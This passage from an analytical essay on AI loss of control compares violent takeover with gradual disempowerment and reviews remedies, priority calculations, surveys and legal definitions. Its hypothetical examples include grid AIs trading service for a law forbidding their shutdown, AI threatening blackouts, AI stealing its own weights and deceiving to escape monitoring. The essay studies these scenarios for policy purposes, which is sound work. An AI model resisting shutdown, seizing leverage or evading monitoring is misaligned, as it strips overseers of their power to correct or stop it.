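Suppose a company gives \$1 billion to a foundation. In 2045, independent investigators will examine whether a certain model revealed its misalignment, reported the security flaws it knew about and committed no sabotage. If it did all this, the foundation will spend the money on lawful, harmless projects that the model has chosen.

In the other offer, the AI systems that run a country's power grid promise ten years of uninterrupted service in exchange for a law that permanently forbids switching them off.

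| Step | Fixed future payment | Right to run without an off-switch |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The company can give away its own money | Needs a legislature, which would also bind later generations |
| Future power | Changes little if trustees control the spending | Removes humans' main means of refusing later demands |
| Reversal | The company loses the money but no authority | Parliament can repeal the law, but may be unable to enforce the repeal |
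| Compliance | Engineers can test reported flaws now; investigators judge sabotage later | People can see that the grid works, but have little power to punish a breach |
| A stronger AI | May abandon the deal, but humans can still shut it down | Becomes more dangerous, and humans have given up their best response |

The fixed payment works least well if the AI grows stronger. In the earlier example, compensation worth 10 would have satisfied an AI whose defection reduced humans' chances by 5 percentage points, but not one whose defection reduced them by 15 points. A fixed sum might also look trivial in the much richer economy of 2045. Promising a percentage of future wealth would solve that problem, but could become enormously expensive. Keeping the sum fixed and negotiating again before training a more capable model would be safer.

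*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes something close to the second offer. It would give AI systems legal ownership of their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of the computing resources they need to exist. These rights would be as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. The paper argues that AI systems would keep this contract partly because it would protect them from each other. That gives them a reason to keep a contract among themselves, but such a contract need not include humans.

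People can give an AI some legal protection and still keep the off-switch. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) points out that human rights conflict all the time and that legal systems have ways to resolve them. It argues that balancing rights against each other and following due process could reconcile AI rights with human safety.

Using this approach, the government could make the grid systems a counteroffer. Officials could suspend them immediately in an emergency, but would have to preserve their weights and hold a hearing before deleting them. This order is crucial because the systems would be suspended while they argued their case. In the original example, ministers agreed to a hearing before any shutdown, so the systems could keep running in the meantime.

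The power to suspend the systems would be of little use if the country couldn't survive without them. Before signing, the government would need to train enough human operators to run the grid, then test whether they could take over.

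## Setting priorities between violent and non-violent risks

Training people to run a power grid without AI takes money and engineers that a government could use to protect the grid from an AI attack. If it can't do both, it has to decide how much it matters whether humans lose control violently or peacefully. The distinction should affect its choice when a measure works against only one kind of loss, when a measure turns one kind into the other, or when one kind is much worse.

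### Whether the death toll should change anyone's plans

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AI takes over, but he doubts that moderate disagreement about this figure should affect what people do. He thinks someone who gives a takeover a 10 percent chance of causing extinction should act much like someone who gives it a 90 percent chance, because either way humans would lose their power and the future would probably be much worse.

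This argument depends on how bad a takeover with survivors would be. Suppose extinction has a badness of 100 and a takeover with survivors has a badness of 90. A takeover with a 10 percent chance of extinction then has an average badness of 91, and one with a 90 percent chance has an average of 99. The difference is small, as Greenblatt's view implies. But if a takeover with survivors has a badness of only 10, the averages are 19 and 91. Greenblatt makes the claim only for "typical worldviews", and it suits people who care mostly about the distant future. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has good reason to consider the death toll.

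Greenblatt also notes that some measures could save lives without preventing an eventual takeover. For example, failed takeover attempts might kill many people, and a rogue AI might benefit from starting a pandemic. Stocks of masks and vaccines could then be very valuable even if a later attempt succeeded.

How AI gains power affects which safeguards work. A company that catches an AI trying to steal its own weights should stop it whether a takeover would kill 25 or 90 percent of people. But the company's monitoring wouldn't help a ministry whose officials no longer understand the pension rules. Greenblatt's argument covers only seizures of power, so it doesn't show that the same work would prevent every kind of loss of control.

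### Remedies for gradual disempowerment

Much work on AI takeover concerns AI systems and the companies that build them. *Gradual Disempowerment* instead proposes four kinds of remedy that concern the institutions using AI.

The first is measurement. Governments would track AI's share of national output separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would also track what fraction of major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. They could use the complexity of new laws as a rough sign of whether citizens still understand them.

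Governments could also limit AI's influence by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems can own, and taxing AI revenue to subsidise human work. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps because of the incentives to evade them.

Another approach is to strengthen human influence, for example through faster and more representative democratic procedures. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest AI delegates that argue for people's interests and can keep up with other AI systems. A delegate could represent a citizen in negotiations that move too fast for her to follow. But if she couldn't judge how well it was doing, she would have handed one more decision to an AI.

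Finally, Kulveit and colleagues call for research on "ecosystem alignment", or keeping a whole society of people and AI systems responsive to human values. This is not yet a method, and they acknowledge that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

### Which measures help against which path

The table below compares these four remedies with four more familiar measures. Gradual loss includes both lawful trade and delegation. Nobody has tested these ratings, so each rests only on the reason given for it.

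| Measure | Violent seizure | Concession under threat | Gradual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Helps: AI has less reason to attack | Helps: AI has less reason to make threats | Could worsen: people delegate more to AI they trust |
| Defence against attack | Helps: attacks are less likely to succeed | Mixed: AI can demand less, but may bargain where it would have attacked | Could worsen if AI runs the defences; otherwise little effect |
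| Slower AI progress | Helps: humans have less reason to strike first and more time to test AI | Mixed: humans have time to prepare, but many small demands may replace a war | Helps: institutions have longer to adapt |
| Preserved human leverage | Mixed: AI loses more by killing people it needs, but may attack to remove their leverage | Helps: humans can afford to refuse | Helps: people can take decisions back |
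| Measuring AI influence | Little effect: a secret plot may not show up in statistics | Helps: governments can see when refusal is becoming too costly | Helps: people can notice the decline while it is still reversible |
| Limiting AI influence | Helps: AI controls fewer weapons and vital systems | Helps: AI has less to withhold | Mixed: people keep more decisions, but countries without limits may become dominant |
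| Strengthening human influence | Little effect: better voting does not stop an attack | Mixed: voters may reject a bad deal, or demand one to end a blackout | Mixed: institutions respond more to people, but also to manipulated opinion |
| Ecosystem alignment | Little effect: it does not remove an AI's hidden goals | Little effect: AI could still make threats | Helps if researchers find a method that works |

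The rating of alignment research for gradual loss reflects the fact that gradual loss doesn't require misaligned AI, and that more reliable systems would give a ministry less reason to keep human staff. But a well-aligned AI might warn the ministry that it was losing the ability to manage without AI, and people would probably fare better under such an AI if they did lose control. So the rating is a reason to do other work without reducing alignment research.

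Some measures help on every path. *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies three features of an AI's surroundings that affect the risk of losing control: how critical the systems it works with are, what resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do. A grid AI that may recommend shutting down a power station but not do so itself has fewer ways to cause a blackout. The operator also has to employ someone who can make that decision, which preserves human skill as long as that person doesn't approve every recommendation automatically. However, such restrictions reduce the benefits of AI. A government that can't decide which path is more likely could reasonably start by restricting AI's permissions in power grids, payment systems and the police.

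### Different warnings and different allies

A violent attempt to take control might leave evidence such as stolen weights, sabotaged code or an order for dangerous materials, but a gradual loss of control may give no such warning. Governments could therefore decide in advance what would count as a warning. For example, they could review an AI's authority whenever a drill shows that restoring a service without the AI takes more than a week.

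People who look for slow social changes can spot them early. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites an analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where discussion of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported on it. A company that tested its chatbot only for dangerous abilities would have missed this change.

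Work on the two kinds of risk is also likely to attract different allies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that over half of respondents rated the risk of a catastrophe from losing control of AI at or above the level they considered acceptable. These people are likely to support better defences. But the question was about catastrophe, so the result doesn't show that they would object to handing decisions to AI peacefully, which armed forces have strong reasons to do.

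Trade unions, professional associations and competition regulators may care more about gradual loss of control. MIT's summary of the Delphi study suggests that guardrails on AI models may not be enough to deal with competition between companies or the replacement of human labour. Competition policy and labour protections may be necessary too.

These allies may want incompatible things. A defence ministry might want AI to monitor every computer network in the country, because people are too slow to stop an AI attack. A network engineers' union might oppose this. Someone who worried only about violence would side with the ministry, while someone who also worried about gradual loss of control might ask the ministry to keep enough engineers to run the networks without AI.

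### An invented priority calculation

A simple way to compare risks is to estimate how much expected harm some extra money would prevent. Let *P* be the probability of an outcome, *B* its badness, and *T* its tractability, meaning the fraction of the risk that the money would remove. The value of spending the money is

$$P \times B \times T$$

Suppose a foundation has \$100 million. It sees a 6 percent chance of a violent takeover that causes extinction and a 20 percent chance of a peaceful loss of control. It thinks the money would remove 2 percent of the first risk or 1 percent of the second. Extinction has a badness of 100.

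| | Violent takeover | Peaceful loss, 10% as bad as extinction | Peaceful loss, 90% as bad as extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| Badness | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Fraction of risk removed | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Expected harm prevented | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

Preventing violence is worth six times as much as preventing peaceful loss at the lower rating, but only two-thirds as much at the higher one. The ranking reverses once peaceful loss is rated more than 60 percent as bad as extinction. Two foundations that agree on every forecast could therefore still spend their money differently if one shares Barnett's view that a lawful transfer of power is "not very bad" and the other thinks self-government is essential.

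Tractability can matter just as much. If the money would remove only 0.5 percent of the peaceful risk, preventing violence would come first even if both outcomes were equally bad. If it would remove more than 6 percent, preventing peaceful loss of control would come first even at the lower badness rating. The lack of a concrete plan for stopping gradual disempowerment suggests that the percentage is low. But if few people have worked on the problem, early research could be unusually productive.

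The ranking only shows where the first \$100 million should go. Suppose the foundation has \$300 million, and each additional \$100 million spent on a risk achieves half as much as the one before. If peaceful loss of control is 90 percent as bad as extinction, the foundation should spend \$200 million on preventing peaceful loss and \$100 million on preventing violent takeover. If peaceful loss is 10 percent as bad, all \$300 million should go to preventing violent takeover.

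The calculation so far treats the two risks as separate, but some measures turn one into the other. Suppose a large defence programme reduces the chance of violent takeover from 6 to 4 percent, but in three quarters of the cases where it prevents violence, AI gains control by bargaining instead. The chance of peaceful loss then rises by 1.5 percentage points. The reduction in violent risk is worth 0.02 × 100 = 2. If peaceful loss has a badness of 10, the added risk of it subtracts 0.15, leaving a net benefit of 1.85. At a badness of 90, it subtracts 1.35, leaving 0.65. The programme is worth having in both cases, but someone who considers peaceful loss nearly as bad as extinction should value the programme about a third as much as someone who gives peaceful loss a badness of 10.

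A single badness rating for all peaceful losses is also too crude for a real decision. A future in which people live comfortably under AI rule may deserve a much lower rating than one in which a few survivors live in a nature reserve. The foundation could divide peaceful loss into several outcomes, rate each one, and add up the results.

An individual's best choice also depends on their skills. A specialist in network security would probably do more good by protecting AI companies from theft than by redesigning a pensions ministry, even if gradual disempowerment were the larger risk. Comparing the sizes of the risks is more useful to funders and to people who haven't yet chosen a career.

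### How leaders in the field would move resources

Respondents to the February 2026 survey of attendees at the Summit on Existential Security also said whether the field should devote more or fewer resources to each of several risks. The organisers scored the answers from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more".

Takeover by people using AI, for example to create a permanent authoritarian state, had the highest average, at +0.78. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more or much more work on it. Work on "better futures", which aims to make the long-term future good as well as avoid disaster, averaged +0.51. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14.

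That last score is only slightly negative, and it would have been zero if about eight respondents had each moved their answer up by one step. Answers also varied with how soon respondents expected advanced AI. Those who saw an even chance by 2032 of AI that could do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover. Those who expected such AI later leaned substantially towards less, perhaps because they thought alignment researchers would have enough time.

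The organisers' write-up of the results doesn't mention gradual disempowerment as a category. Respondents who worried about it might have asked for more work on misaligned takeover or better futures, or had no suitable place to express their view. The survey therefore can't show whether they would move resources from violent risks to gradual ones.

Kulveit criticised both the sample and the question. He objected that the organisers had chosen like-minded attendees, recommended memos calling for more work on human takeover, then polled the attendees and presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. He guessed that the group represented about 30 percent of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. The organisers replied that they soon began to order the memos by attendees' votes, and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading the memos.

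The question was also ambiguous, because it didn't say whether total resources would grow. Someone who wanted more work on every risk might give misaligned takeover a +1, while someone with the same priorities who assumed a fixed budget might give it a −1, since funding one risk would leave less for another. An average of −0.14 could therefore reflect how people understood the question as much as what they wanted.

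The Delphi experts, a larger and more varied group, also gave concentrated human power a high priority, placing it among the five risks with the most severe expected harm by 2030, along with dangerous capabilities, competition between AI developers, weapons and cyberattacks, and false information. Neither AI pursuing its own goals nor loss of human agency was among the five. Both might rank higher over a longer period, especially loss of agency, which could take decades to become severe.

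### What would trigger a legal duty

Apollo Research, which studies risks from advanced AI, notes that loss of control appears in a California law, a US Senate bill, the EU's code of practice and some AI companies' safety policies. The official definitions mostly fit AI systems that resist control, so they apply more easily to the AI that demanded a veto over its successors than to the pensions system that nobody could replace.

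The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice, gives developers of the most advanced AI models a voluntary way to comply with some of their obligations under the AI Act. Developers who sign it must always assess the risk of loss of control, whose listed causes include misalignment, deception and power-seeking. This description would cover an AI that ran a power grid and used threats to avoid shutdown, but probably not one that ran a pensions system and obeyed every instruction, even if switching it off would leave millions of people without an income.

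The code's thresholds also suit active resistance better. Developers must define risk levels by what a model can do, although they may add other suitable measures. If they find the risk unacceptable, they must not proceed until they have reduced it, and they may have to withdraw the model. But a country becomes more dependent on AI when its last trained grid operator retires, even though the model's abilities stay the same. A developer could also measure how long a customer would need to recover without AI, but the code doesn't specifically require this.

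A gradual loss of control could still trigger a duty, because developers must also look for wider risks to society. The code's examples include concentration of power and threats to democratic processes, economic security and critical infrastructure. If a developer decided that its model created such a risk, it would have to assess the risk and keep it acceptable. However, the risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and a developer could argue that the cause was its customers' decision to stop training staff. The code places no duty on those customers, and its chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have the developers' obligations.

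California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, is more closely tied to physical harm. Developers must report a loss of control over one of their most advanced models if it causes death or injury. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than \$1 billion in damage. Developers may also have to report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of such a catastrophe. A government's peaceful surrender of its veto over AI systems would not meet any of these conditions.

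The International AI Safety Report's 2026 definition of loss of control covers AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible", as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). "Extremely costly" could apply to a country that would face a ruinous blackout if it switched off the AI running its power grid. But the report's section on loss of control deals only with AI that actively undermines control, and its discussion of human autonomy only partly covers loss through over-reliance. The report creates no duties for anyone, and it says experts would find it difficult to set a threshold for mandatory precautions.

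The Singapore Consensus explicitly includes gradual loss of control, in which AI systems slowly gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. It calls for research and discussion on how to keep institutions under meaningful human control, but it sets priorities for researchers and has no legal force.

The closest existing duty may come from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which isn't specifically about AI. Since January 2025, it has required banks and insurers to plan how they would leave a technology supplier that supports a critical function. The requirement could apply to a bank that relied on an outside company's AI to make its lending decisions. But the bank could comply by planning to switch to another company's AI, even if none of its staff could make those decisions.
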